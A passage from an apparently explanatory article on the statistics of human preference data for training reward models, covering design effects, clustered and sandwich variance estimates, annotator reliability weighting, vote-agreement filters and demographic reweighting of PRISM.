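A similar pattern appears in regressions where some observations are noisier than others. Hounyo (2026), in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?*, shows that extra noise affects a coefficient only to the extent that it falls on observations informative about that coefficient. In one simulated regression, allowing for unequal noise multiplied the variance of one coefficient by 2.37 and left that of another unchanged. In a second simulation, the noisiest observations carried little information about the slope, and the correct variance was a tenth of the conventional figure. Hounyo extends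 the argument to clusters, where the same correlations can raise the variance of one estimate and lower that of another.

### The labelling trap

In most preference datasets, each judgement has its own pair of answers, often in random order, rather than comparing the same two assistants throughout. To estimate ρ_a, a developer might record whether the annotator preferred the first answer and check whether this label is correlated within annotators. The correlation can be zero however strong the annotators' tastes are.

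Suppose half of the annotators choose the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. The longer answer comes first in a random half of the pairs, so every annotator picks the first answer 50% of the time. Knowing that an annotator picked the first answer in one pair doesn't help predict whether they will pick it in the next. These labels have an intraclass correlation of zero, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the judgements are independent.

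The correlation appears once the developer multiplies by the length difference. Let x_i be 1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if the second is. Annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time overall, so the fitted model gives the first answer a probability of 0.6 when it is longer and 0.4 when it is shorter. In both cases, (y_i − p_i)x_i is 0.4 if the annotator chose the longer answer and −0.6 otherwise. This product has a variance of 0.24. The two groups' rates lie 20 percentage points either side of the average, so differences between annotators account for 0.2², or 0.04, of that variance. The intraclass correlation is

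0.04 / 0.24 = 0.17

With 20 judgements from each annotator, the clustering factor is 4.17. If the 1,000 judgements had equal weight, they would be equivalent to 240 independent ones for estimating the effect of length. The weights in the running example reduce this to 154.

MacKinnon and colleagues note that inference generally depends on the properties of the pulls. For clusters of M observations each, they give the factor 1 + (M − 1)ρ_s, which is Kish's cluster formula with the correlation between pulls, ρ_s, in place of the correlation between labels. They also describe a model in which a shared influence affects some members of a cluster more than others, as a good teacher might help some students more. In the length example, the shared influence is the annotator's taste, and its effect on the label changes direction with the order of the answers.

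Economists often give each cluster its own constant in the regression to account for whatever its members have in common. Under the same model, this removes the correlation within clusters only if the shared influence affects all members equally. In the length example, a constant for each annotator would not help, because all annotators pick the first answer equally often.

Correlation in the label can also suggest a problem where there is none. If some annotators tend to click on the first answer regardless of its content, the label is correlated within annotators. But when the order of the answers is random, this habit adds no correlation to the pulls on the coefficient for length.

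The sandwich formula avoids both mistakes because the pulls do not depend on which answer the developer lists first. Swapping the answers flips the signs of both y_i − p_i and x_i, and the two changes cancel. The formula works even for a file that always lists the chosen answer first, so that the label is the same in every row. The running example avoids the problem more simply, because its label records whether the annotator picked the new assistant, which is the preference the developer wants to estimate.

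### Comparisons from the same ranking

Judgements can also be correlated because they share a prompt. The dependence is strongest when the developer derives several comparisons from one person's ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, many of which follow from others. For example, ranking A above B and B above C implies ranking A above C.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose K answers are equally good, so every ranking is equally likely. A beats both B and C with probability 1/3, whereas with independent comparisons the probability would be 1/4. The correlation between the two results is (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4), or 1/3. Answer A takes part in K − 1 comparisons, and Kish's cluster formula gives

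design effect = 1 + (K − 2)/3 = (K + 1)/3

The same factor applies to the coefficient of any feature, although it would change if some answers were clearly better than others.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Design effect | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 3.33 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine responses is worth three times as much as a ranking of four, even though it contains six times as many pairs.

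OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and the reward model overfitted (it learned details of the training data that did not generalise) after a single pass. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, each answer appears in K − 1 pairs, so one pass over the shuffled data could use the same answer for up to eight updates. The researchers instead put all the pairs from a prompt into the training batch as a single element. The overfitting stopped, the model predicted held-out judgements much better, and training needed less computation because the model processed each answer only once. Lambert writes that developers typically group comparisons in this way. The 36 pairs are still not independent when they are grouped.

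Kish's weights-only formula ignores the dependence within rankings, so it overstates both the effective sample size and the information lost through OpenAI's weights, which gave a pair from a ranking of four six times the weight of a pair from a ranking of nine. For one ranking of each size, independent of each other, the formula gives an effective sample size of 42 with equal weights and 20.6 with OpenAI's weights, an apparent loss of half the information. After allowing for the dependence, the figures are 13.6 and 10.8, a loss of about a fifth. The most precise weights would give a pair from the smaller ranking twice the weight of a pair from the larger one, for an effective sample size of 14.4.

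### Annotators and prompts together

Clustering by prompt does not account for the correlation between one person's judgments on different prompts. The dataset for InstructGPT's reward model had 33,000 training prompts, but OpenAI employed only about 40 contractors. If each contractor did an equal share of the work, and the effects of the same contractor's comparisons on a coefficient had a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size for estimating that coefficient among similar people could never exceed 40/0.1, or 400.

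When several annotators judge each prompt and each annotator judges many prompts, neither kind of cluster fits inside the other. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, propose a variance estimate for this situation, which also works for logistic regression:

V = V_annotator + V_prompt − V_both

Each term is a sandwich estimate with different clusters. V_annotator groups judgements by annotator and V_prompt groups them by prompt. V_both groups judgements that share the same annotator and prompt, and subtracting it keeps the formula from counting them twice. The subtraction occasionally produces a negative variance, which is a sign that the data contain too few clusters.

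In MultiPref, where four people judge each pair of answers, the developer needs all three terms. In PRISM, each prompt belongs to one annotator, so V_prompt and V_both are equal and cancel. Clustering by annotator is then enough if annotators are independent of one another.

For rankings, clustering by prompt keeps all pairs with a common answer together. This avoids a problem with clustering by answer, once for the answer in first position and once for the one in second. *Design-based theory for covariate adjustment in generalized pairwise comparisons* (2026) describes the problem in a similar approach to comparisons between all pairs of people in a study, where clustering on one position misses the pairs in which the same person appears in the other. Ignoring the clusters altogether is much worse, and understates the variance by an order of magnitude.

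### Weights in neural networks

The sandwich formula assumes that the weights determine trade-offs, such as how closely the model fits each group when specialists and ordinary annotators disagree and it can't fit both. But a large neural network may be able to score the chosen answer higher in every training pair. It can then lower the loss on all the pairs at once by widening the score differences, so there is no trade-off for the weights to determine.

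Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with image classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data they had no clear relationship to the share of test images labelled as dogs. The result was much the same when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels too. This is relevant to preference data, which contain many inconsistent choices. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained mathematically why the effect fades.

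Training usually stops much earlier, however. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned a language model, BERT, to recognise paraphrases. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied this early stage using images from four classes, two of which had ten times as many examples as the others. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With higher weights on the rare classes, it learned all four by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weights change the order of learning, but both versions eventually reach the same predictions.

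Reward models probably belong to the early stage of training, since OpenAI's began to overfit after one pass through the data. Wang and colleagues' multiplier for strong preferences improved their reward model's benchmark score, so weights can matter in practice. But the weights' influence depends on when training stops, and giving specialists a weight of 4 does not necessarily give them half the influence on the final model.

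The effect of the weights also depends on the data. If two annotators choose opposite answers from the same pair, as happens in MultiPref, no scoring function can agree with both, so the weights still affect the trade-off between them. In a dataset with one judgement per prompt, a large enough network could agree with every annotator, even if their tastes conflict.

Some developers train only the last layer of a network, which makes the reward model a logistic regression on fixed features. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, find that weights still work here if the features cannot separate the training data, but that the best weight depends on the number of features per example. If a rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight for it is 4. With one feature for every five examples, their formula for equal error rates gives 7. With two or more features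 for every five examples, no weight can make the error rates equal. The formula assumes a squared loss and normally distributed features, so it does not give the right multiplier for a reward model, but it shows that the usual weight of 4 can be too low.

Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for the last layer of LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model from Meta. A developer with 1,000 judgements would have about four features per judgement, which is normally enough to fit every judgement perfectly. Having only one feature for every five judgements would require about 20,000 judgements.

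Evidence from the fine-tuning of language models is also mixed. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) selects training examples and then calculates weights for them. The weights were counterproductive when calculated from raw gradients (the parameter changes implied by each example), but they helped once the calculation accounted for how the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the model, rescales those gradients. Other details of training can also alter the weights. Sana and colleagues divide the loss in each training batch by the batch's total weight, so a judgement's influence depends partly on which others are in its batch. If a batch contained only specialists' judgements, their extra weight would cancel out.

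A developer can restore some of the weights' influence by penalising large parameters, as happened in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but the size of the penalty then partly determines how much the specialists count. Removing data affected the predictions more reliably. In the running example, the developer could keep only 200 of the 800 ordinary judgements, so specialists supply half of the data without any weights. Ignoring correlations, the effective sample size is then 400, compared with 640 for weighting. Stromberg and colleagues likewise find that a well-chosen weight outperforms discarding data when only the last layer is trained.

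### What the formulas leave out

For a neural reward model, Kish's formula and the sandwich formula both use the weights in the loss, which may differ from the influence that judgements have on the final model. The sandwich formula also assumes that the features are fixed and that training reaches the minimum of the loss, but a neural network learns its features from the same judgements, and developers usually stop training before the minimum. If the model can fit every judgement, the loss may have no minimum at finite parameter values, as when every annotator picks the new assistant.

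The number of annotators also limits the variance formula. The pulls from 50 annotators add up to zero at the minimum of the loss, so they can vary in at most 49 independent directions. If the model has 4,096 features, the formula assigns exactly zero variance to some combinations of coefficients, even though the developer has no reason to be certain about them.

Part of the variation comes from training rather than from the annotators. Neural networks start from random parameters, so two training runs on the same judgements can give different models. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with cats and dogs, on average 78% of the networks that differed only in their random start agreed on the label of a test image. Collecting more judgements or weighting them more equally would not necessarily reduce this variation.

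Liu, Shi and Sun regard valid measures of uncertainty for reward models as a largely open problem, especially when annotators differ and developers choose new comparisons based on earlier results. A language model trained with the reward model may also produce answers unlike any in the preference data. With fixed features, doubling every feature difference between two answers quadruples the variance of their predicted score difference. This calculation assumes that the fitted relationship still holds for answers outside the data. A developer can measure some of the remaining uncertainty by retraining the reward model on resampled annotators, but this cannot show how people would judge kinds of answers they have never compared.

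## When the developer chooses the weights

Developers' weights are rarely haphazard in Kish's sense, so how well his formula works depends on how the developer chose them. If the developer fixes the weights before collecting any judgements, the variance formula can still hold, but the weights change what the average estimates. Weights based on the noise in each judgement can raise precision even though the formula shows a loss of precision. Weights calculated from the judgements themselves violate the formula's assumption that weights are fixed.

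### Weights fixed in advance

Suppose the developer settles on weights of 1 and 4 before collecting any judgements. Ordinary annotators turn out to pick the new assistant 60% of the time and specialists 45% of the time, perhaps because specialists notice factual errors that others miss. Leaving correlations aside, the weighted win rate has a variance of

(0.24/800 + 0.2475/200) / 4 = 0.000384

where 0.24 and 0.2475 are the values of p(1 − p) for the two groups. A simple random sample of 1,000 judgements from the same mixture of people would have a win rate of 57% and a variance of 0.000245. The actual design effect is therefore 1.57, almost the same as the 1.5625 from Kish's formula.

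The weights change the estimate much more than its standard error. The estimate falls from 57% to 52.5%, while the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points. With the correlations assumed earlier (ρ_a = 0.1 and ρ_g = 0.02), the standard error rises by about one point, from 4.0 to 5.0, which is still much less than the 4.5-point change in the estimate.

If the judgements are independent, the shift is enough to change the developer's conclusion. The 95% interval for the plain average runs from 54% to 60%, so people seem to prefer the new assistant. The interval for the weighted average runs from 49% to 56%, which includes 50%, so it is unclear whether they do. The lost precision alone would not have changed the conclusion, because an interval of the same width around 57% would still lie entirely above 50%.

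Neither average is wrong, since each estimates the preferences of a different mixture of people. If specialists have a share s of the total weight, the expected win rate is 60% − 15s percentage points, and Kish's formula becomes

n_eff = 1 / [(1 − s)²/800 + s²/200]

| Whose preferences the developer wants | Specialists' share of weight | Weight of a specialist's judgement | Win rate | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
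| All users, if 2% are specialists | 2% | 0.08 | 59.7% | 832 |
| The annotators as recruited | 20% | 1 | 57.0% | 1,000 |
| Both groups equally | 50% | 4 | 52.5% | 640 |
| Specialists only | 100% | Ordinary judgements get 0 | 45.0% | 200 |

The effective sample size is highest in the second row, but specialists have 20% of the weight there only because the developer recruited ten of them. If a developer chose weights to maximise n_eff, each group's influence would depend on how many of its members were recruited. Demographic weights, such as those Sana and colleagues calculated for PRISM, are instead based on each group's share in population statistics.

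### Bias and total error

An estimate can be imprecise, and it can also be wrong on average. Its bias is the distance between its long-run mean and the target quantity. The mean squared error combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the developer wants the two groups to count equally, so the target is 52.5%. The weighted average has no bias and a typical error of 2.0 points. The plain average has a bias of 4.5 points and a typical error of √(0.045² + 0.0155²), or 4.8 points. For this target, the plain average of 1,000 judgements is only as accurate as an unbiased average of 110.

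Weighting increases the variance, so it is worthwhile only if the groups disagree enough. If their win rates differ by d, the plain average has a bias of 0.3d, because specialists have 20% of the weight when they should have 50%. Setting (0.3d)² equal to the extra variance, 0.24 × (1/640 − 1/1,000), gives d = 0.039. With independent judgements, weighting reduces the total error if the groups differ by more than about four percentage points. With the correlations above, the extra variance is larger and the threshold is about ten points. Recruiting more annotators from more vendors lowers the threshold, because it reduces the variance but not the bias.

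Little and Vartivarian study the same trade-off in surveys that some people do not answer. The survey organisation knows something about everyone it contacted, such as their region, and uses it to sort them into groups. It then weights each respondent by the inverse of the group's response rate. Little and Vartivarian show that the result depends on whether response rates differ between groups and whether the answers do. They simulated samples of 400 people, about half of whom responded, from a population with a mean of 26.4. The table gives the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) in four of their scenarios:

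| Do response rates differ between groups? | Do answers differ? | Error without weights | Error with weights | Kish's estimate of the error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly | Strongly | 7.02 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Slightly | Strongly | 1.15 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Strongly | No | 1.07 | 1.66 | 1.61 |
| Slightly | No | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.06 |

The weights vary by about the same amount in the first and third rows, but in the first they remove a large bias, while in the third they increase the error by more than half for no benefit. Kish's formula is accurate when the answers do not differ between groups. When the answers do differ, the formula overstates the error by about 30%, because the weights also correct for chance. If a group happens to respond less than usual in one sample, its weights rise to compensate.

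The specialist multiplier brings no such gain, because the developer fixed the numbers of ordinary and specialist judgements in advance, leaving no random imbalance to correct. A developer who recruited annotators at random and then weighted them to known population shares could benefit if the groups have different preferences. Weighting by a trait unrelated to people's choices only reduces precision.

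Little and Vartivarian also tried choosing between the weighted and unweighted averages separately for each survey question, using an estimate of the total error. This method did best overall in their simulations. But when the weights were purely harmful, as in the third row, it reduced the error only from 1.66 to 1.41, because estimates from a single sample often led to the wrong choice. The method is less suited to a reward model, which the developer trains with one set of weights and then uses for every question.

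### Later formulas from survey statistics

Survey statisticians have since developed design effects that account for the relationship between weights and answers. Spencer's measure for totals accounts for a single known variable, such as the chance of selection. Henry and Valliant, in *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, allow for several variables and for calibration, which adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches known population totals.

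To test their measure, Henry and Valliant built an artificial population of 50,000 non-profit organisations from American tax returns and drew 10,000 samples at each of three sizes. They calibrated the weights to the organisations' known assets and revenue. Compared with the original weights, calibration cut the mean squared error for total expenses by a factor of 35 to 50, because expenses closely follow revenue. For total liabilities, which are less closely related to assets and revenue, the factor was only about 1.2. Kish's formula greatly overestimated the design effect for both.

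These measures need the answers as well as the weights, so they give a different design effect for each question. They are mainly useful for planning, when a developer has data from an earlier project and wants to know how a new set of weights would perform. After collecting the judgements, the developer can estimate the variance directly with the sandwich formula, as long as the weights did not come from the same judgements.

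### Weights matched to noise

Some judgements are noisier than others, and giving them less weight can make an average more precise. Suppose 1,000 annotators rate the same answer independently and have the same average opinion. The errors have a variance of 1 for half of the ratings and 4 for the other half. With equal weights, the variance of the average is

(500 × 1 + 500 × 4) / 1,000² = 0.0025

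Now give the precise ratings a weight of 4 and the noisy ones a weight of 1. The total weight is 2,500, and the variance is

(500 × 4² × 1 + 500 × 1² × 4) / 2,500² = 0.0016

The weights cut the variance by 36%, from 0.0025 to 0.0016. The true design effect is, by definition, the ratio of the new variance to the old, or 0.64, which gives an effective sample size of 1,563. Kish's formula assumes that every judgement has the same variance, so it gives an effective sample size of 735, more than a quarter below the actual sample size.

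Kish's formula also gives an effective sample size of 735 if the developer mistakenly assigns the weight of 4 to the noisy ratings. The variance is then 0.0052, more than three times as high as with the correct weights. The list of weights is the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only the weights gives the same result for both.

Weights of 4 and 1 are the best possible choice here. If rating i has error variance v_i, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

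(Σw_i)² ≤ Σw_i²v_i × Σ(1/v_i)

and dividing by (Σw_i)² and by Σ(1/v_i) gives a lower limit on the variance:

Σw_i²v_i / (Σw_i)² ≥ 1 / Σ(1/v_i)

The two sides are equal when each weight is proportional to 1/v_i. In the example, the right-hand side is 1/(500/1 + 500/4) = 1/625 = 0.0016. With those weights, the 1,000 ratings give the same precision as 625 of the more precise ratings.

To use such weights, a developer has to know how noisy each annotator is, for example from ratings of the same answer on different days. If this information comes from separate data, the weights are fixed and the variance formula with v_i holds. But estimates from small samples are rough. With 20 ratings from one annotator and normally distributed errors, the standard error of the estimated error variance would be about a third of the true variance.

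The example also assumes that noisy and precise annotators have the same opinions on average, which may not be true. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The half of the annotators who rated similar prompts more consistently gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Dropping the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, noise-matched weights would raise the average harm rating in this dataset as well as change its precision.

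### Weights that depend on the judgements

Wang and colleagues' multiplier for strong preferences depends on the annotators' own grades. Suppose 600 people slightly prefer answer A and 400 strongly prefer answer B. With weights of 1 and 3, A's share falls from 60% to 33% (600/1,800), which reverses the result. A developer who cares about how strongly people feel may want this. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 771, which does not show that the winner has changed.

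The problem is worse when the weights come from a fitted model. Suppose a developer has 1,000 independent judgements, 600 for the new assistant and 400 for the old. The developer fits the one-parameter reward model and then, to reduce the influence of mistakes, weights each judgement by the probability that the model assigns to it. The majority's judgements get a weight of 0.6 and the minority's get 0.4. The new win rate is

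600 × 0.6 / (600 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.4) = 69%

Repeating the procedure gives 77%, then 84%, and 99% after ten rounds. The weights turn an ordinary difference of opinion into near unanimity without anyone making a mistake.

After the first round, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 966 and a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Both are wrong because the weights would be different in another sample. The first round squares the odds in favour of the new assistant, so it doubles both the log-odds and their standard error. The true standard error of the win rate is 2.8 points, and the effective sample size is 282. The sandwich formula would be wrong for the same reason if the developer treated the weights as fixed.

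### Learning the reliability of each judgement

More careful methods try to leave ordinary disagreement alone. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1. If the language model being trained gives the recorded choice a probability of p, they model the chance of seeing that choice as

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

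At a reliability of 1, training treats the label as correct. At ½, the expression equals ½ for every p, so the label has no influence. At 0, training treats the label as reversed.

The method first trains a model with ordinary DPO and compares every label with the model's predictions. Labels that match the predictions, or contradict them only mildly, keep a reliability of exactly 1. Labels that contradict them strongly get a lower value. The method then alternates between retraining the model and updating the reliabilities.

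These reliabilities are not multipliers on the loss, so Kish's formula does not apply to them. Suppose 900 labels have a reliability of 1 and the other 100 have a reliability of ½. Those 100 labels contribute nothing, but the formula gives an effective sample size of 976. If they instead have a reliability of 0 and the reversals are correct, all 1,000 labels are useful, but the formula gives 900.

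A developer also can't learn much about a label's reliability from that label alone. Luo and colleagues consider a case where half of all labels are reversed, and someone who knows the answers' true scores has to decide whether a given label is one of them. If the scores differ by d, even the best rule makes a mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a one-point difference and 3% for 3.5 points. When two answers have close scores, a label favoring the lower-scoring one is therefore weak evidence that the label was reversed.

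Luo and colleagues' experiments reflect this limit. In simulations where they reversed labels only on clear-cut comparisons, the method flagged 95% of the reversed labels and less than 1% of the correct ones. They then trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. The method found about 30% of the reversed labels and flagged 11–13% of the others, so at least half of its flags were false alarms.

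The new method still helped the final model. In a comparison scored by a separate reward model, its answers won 53–55% of the time against those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. When ordinary DPO was trained on the partly reversed labels, its win rate against the same model fell from 46% to 35% as the share of reversed labels rose. Some of the new method's benefit has little to do with correcting reversed labels, because it won 53% of the time even when no labels were reversed.

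Randomly reversing labels imitates careless clicking reasonably well, but people with different tastes disagree in a pattern. Luo and colleagues also simulated this case more closely by making the reversals depend on a feature of the answers. The angle between the estimated and true directions of preference was 0.57 radians, hardly better than the 0.59 of ordinary DPO. When all the labels were correct, the angle was 0.15.

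*Patterning in Practice* also reverses some labels, but to improve a reward model's results on a benchmark rather than to correct mistakes. It calculates how each of 74,508 training pairs affects the model's losses on RM-Bench, which includes hard cases where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. It then chooses weights intended to lower the loss on those cases. The weights have a mean of 0.966 and a standard deviation of 0.563, and about 5% are negative. For pairs with negative weights, the researchers swap the chosen and rejected answers and use the weight's absolute value.

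Kish's formula, applied to the published mean and standard deviation, gives a design effect of 1.34 and an effective sample size of about 55,600. This modest loss doesn't reflect how much the weights changed the model's accuracy. Accuracy on the hard cases rose from 42% to 57%. But on harmless requests that an assistant should answer, accuracy on the easy cases, where length and formatting favour the better answer, fell from 96% to 52%. The weights target a benchmark result, and the effective sample size cannot show whether they moved the model closer to what any group of people prefers.

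### Learning the reliability of each annotator

Estimating one reliability for each annotator gives a method more evidence to work with, because it can use everything that person did. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, put the reliability inside the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator s prefers A to B) = σ(β_s(r_A − r_B))

An annotator with reliability β = 1 follows the shared scores, one with β = 0 clicks at random, and one with β = −1 systematically chooses the worse answer. The method alternately estimates the scores from the current reliabilities and the reliabilities from the current scores.

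This version of noise-matching suits choices between two answers. Unreliable annotators have a lower β, meaning that their choices follow the scores less closely, but the variance of their choices is hardly different. A random click has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.24 for a sincere choice with a 60% win rate. When two answers have nearly equal scores, the information in a judgement is proportional to β², so 500 judgements with β = 1 and 500 with β = 0.5 carry as much information as 500 + 125 = 625 fully reliable ones. The figure is the same as for the ratings because halving β has the same effect as quadrupling the error variance.

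Shejole and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with known answers. In one, 4,091 people had made about 250,000 choices about which of two faces was older. The method ranked 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. The gain was small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed easy cases. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The method helped more when the researchers added simulated spammers to the face data, who made up as much as 44% of the workforce. The plain model then got much worse, while the new method still performed well.

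A person who often misjudges age is unreliable because age has a correct answer, but preferences may not have one. The method measures reliability by agreement with scores that come mostly from other people. In the running example, ordinary annotators supply 80% of the judgements. If specialists disagree with them because they notice factual errors, the method may estimate a low β for the specialists and reduce their influence, even though the developer wanted to give them four times the weight.

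A method that allows negative reliability can go further and count an annotator's choices as evidence for the opposite preference. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula to train simulated robots from the preferences of several experts. They point out that reversing every score and every expert's reliability leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The data alone therefore cannot show which experts are reliable and which are adversarial, so the method assumes that most are reliable. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer longer answers and 40% always prefer shorter ones. Such a method could give the second group a negative reliability and count their choices as evidence for longer answers.

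Twenty judgements per person are also too few to separate careless annotators from ordinary ones. Suppose each annotator judges the same 20 prompts as a colleague, and ordinary annotators agree with the colleague 72.6% of the time, as OpenAI's contractors did. Someone who clicks at random agrees half the time. If the developer removes everyone with fewer than 13 agreements, it removes 87% of the random clickers but also 16% of the ordinary annotators. If 5% of the workforce clicks at random, more than three quarters of the people removed are ordinary annotators.

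### Keeping the votes that agree

A simpler approach is to collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep those that agree. Suppose five people judge a pair, each preferring answer A with probability 0.6, and the developer keeps three votes for whichever answer has the majority. The kept votes favour A whenever at least three of the five do:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

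A true preference of 60% becomes 68%. The score difference that a Bradley–Terry model would fit almost doubles. Larger majorities also grow:

| True share preferring A | Share after the filter | True score difference | Score difference after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 68% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 84% | 0.85 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 90% | 99% | 2.20 | 4.75 |

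The three votes kept for each pair are always identical, so their correlation is 1. Kish's cluster formula gives a design effect of 1 + 2 × 1, or 3, so the three votes count as one. A file of 1,000 pairs contains 3,000 equally weighted votes, so the weights-only formula gives an effective sample size of 3,000, but the true figure is 1,000. An analyst who receives only the filtered file may take the perfect agreement as a sign of quality.

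The filter helps if the developer wants to know which answer most people prefer. A single vote identifies that answer 60% of the time, and the majority of five votes identifies it 68% of the time. But the 68% is not the share of people who prefer that answer.

Nvidia used a filter of this kind for its HelpSteer datasets, though with grades instead of yes-or-no votes. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three people first rated each answer from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer, and Nvidia kept only the three of the five ratings that agreed most. Answers received 3.41 ratings on average, which implies that about a fifth of them went to five people.

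The distortion remains even if the developer collects extra votes only after a disagreement. With yes-or-no votes, the developer would stop after three identical votes and otherwise collect two more. Three identical votes already decide the majority of five, so the result would again be 68%. The figure does not apply exactly to HelpSteer2, because the three closest ratings need not be identical and the researchers recruited extra raters only after large disagreements.

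The vendor also excluded raters who consistently disagreed with others, and the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings were still too far apart. In total, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all ratings. Clearer instructions and the filters raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.47 in the first round of collection to 0.79 in the final data.

For each direct comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference, the team again kept the three most similar grades. A grade of −3 means that the first answer is much better, and 1 means that the second is slightly better. If five annotators gave −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1, the average would be −0.6, in favour of the first answer. The filter would drop the two −3s, which are the strongest grades, and record a slight preference for the second answer.

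Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later applied the same rule on a larger scale in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, to more than 40,000 samples. They excluded samples on which even the three closest grades differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. A missed error is a good reason to distrust a label, but the rule also excludes subjective tasks, whose subjectivity is a reason to collect more opinions.

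*HPSv3* (2025), a reward model for AI-generated images, used an even stricter filter on much of its data. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair of images, and the developers trained only on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95%. If this means that more than 95% of the annotators agreed, only unanimous pairs qualify, since 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. A pair that splits people 60 to 40 would then have about a 1% chance of passing the filter with nine independent annotators.

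### Careless work and sincere minorities

Developers have good reasons to filter preference data. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the assistant offers to help. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such scores do not reflect any preference, and that a reward model should not learn from them.

Filtered data can also produce good reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same language model on HelpSteer2 and on its predecessor, which had one annotator per answer. The reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench, and the other scored 66.1. HelpSteer2 also had better answers and more detailed quality checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

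Agreement with other people measures both care and conformity. *HPSv3* required annotators to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs of images before they could start work. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, and a careful person who shares the artists' taste on 70% of pairs has only a 24% chance. The test therefore excludes most careful people whose taste differs moderately from the artists', as well as careless people. That is reasonable if the developer wants to know what artists like, but less so if the developer wants to know what everyone who looks at images prefers.

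Comparing annotators with themselves is fairer to minorities than comparing them with each other. If a developer shows some pairs twice, a person with unusual but stable tastes will usually make the same choice again, while someone clicking at random will do so half the time. The harm ratings in PluriHarms show that the test is not neutral, and sincere people also change their minds about close pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, psychological and other traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers cannot easily screen for it in advance. They leave open whether filtering on consistency produces better reward models.

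Careless judgements may distort a win rate estimate less than the filter meant to remove them. If a tenth of all judgements are random clicks, a true win rate of 60% appears as 59%. Keeping three agreeing votes out of five raises a true 60% to 68%. Random clicks would have to make up more than 80% of the judgements to lower the estimate by as much.

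## A test case: reweighting PRISM to match US adults

Demographic weights depend on who the annotators are rather than what they choose, so they avoid the problems of weights calculated from judgements. Sana and colleagues used PRISM to compare two ways of making preference data resemble US adults. One gives all the annotators unequal weights, and the other keeps a panel of only 145 people. The panel produced the better-ranked model, although the weighted data had at least as many effective annotators.

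### The annotators and their scores

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. About a quarter lived in the US and nearly as many in the UK. Half were under 35, and 59% had a university degree. 32% were Christian, compared with 63% of US adults in Pew Research Center's *About Three-in-Ten U.S. Adults Are Now Religiously Unaffiliated* (2021).

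Participants filled in a survey and then held up to six conversations with language models. They chose the topics, though some conversations had to concern their values or something controversial. In the opening turn, up to four models answered, and the participant scored each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn for the participant to score.

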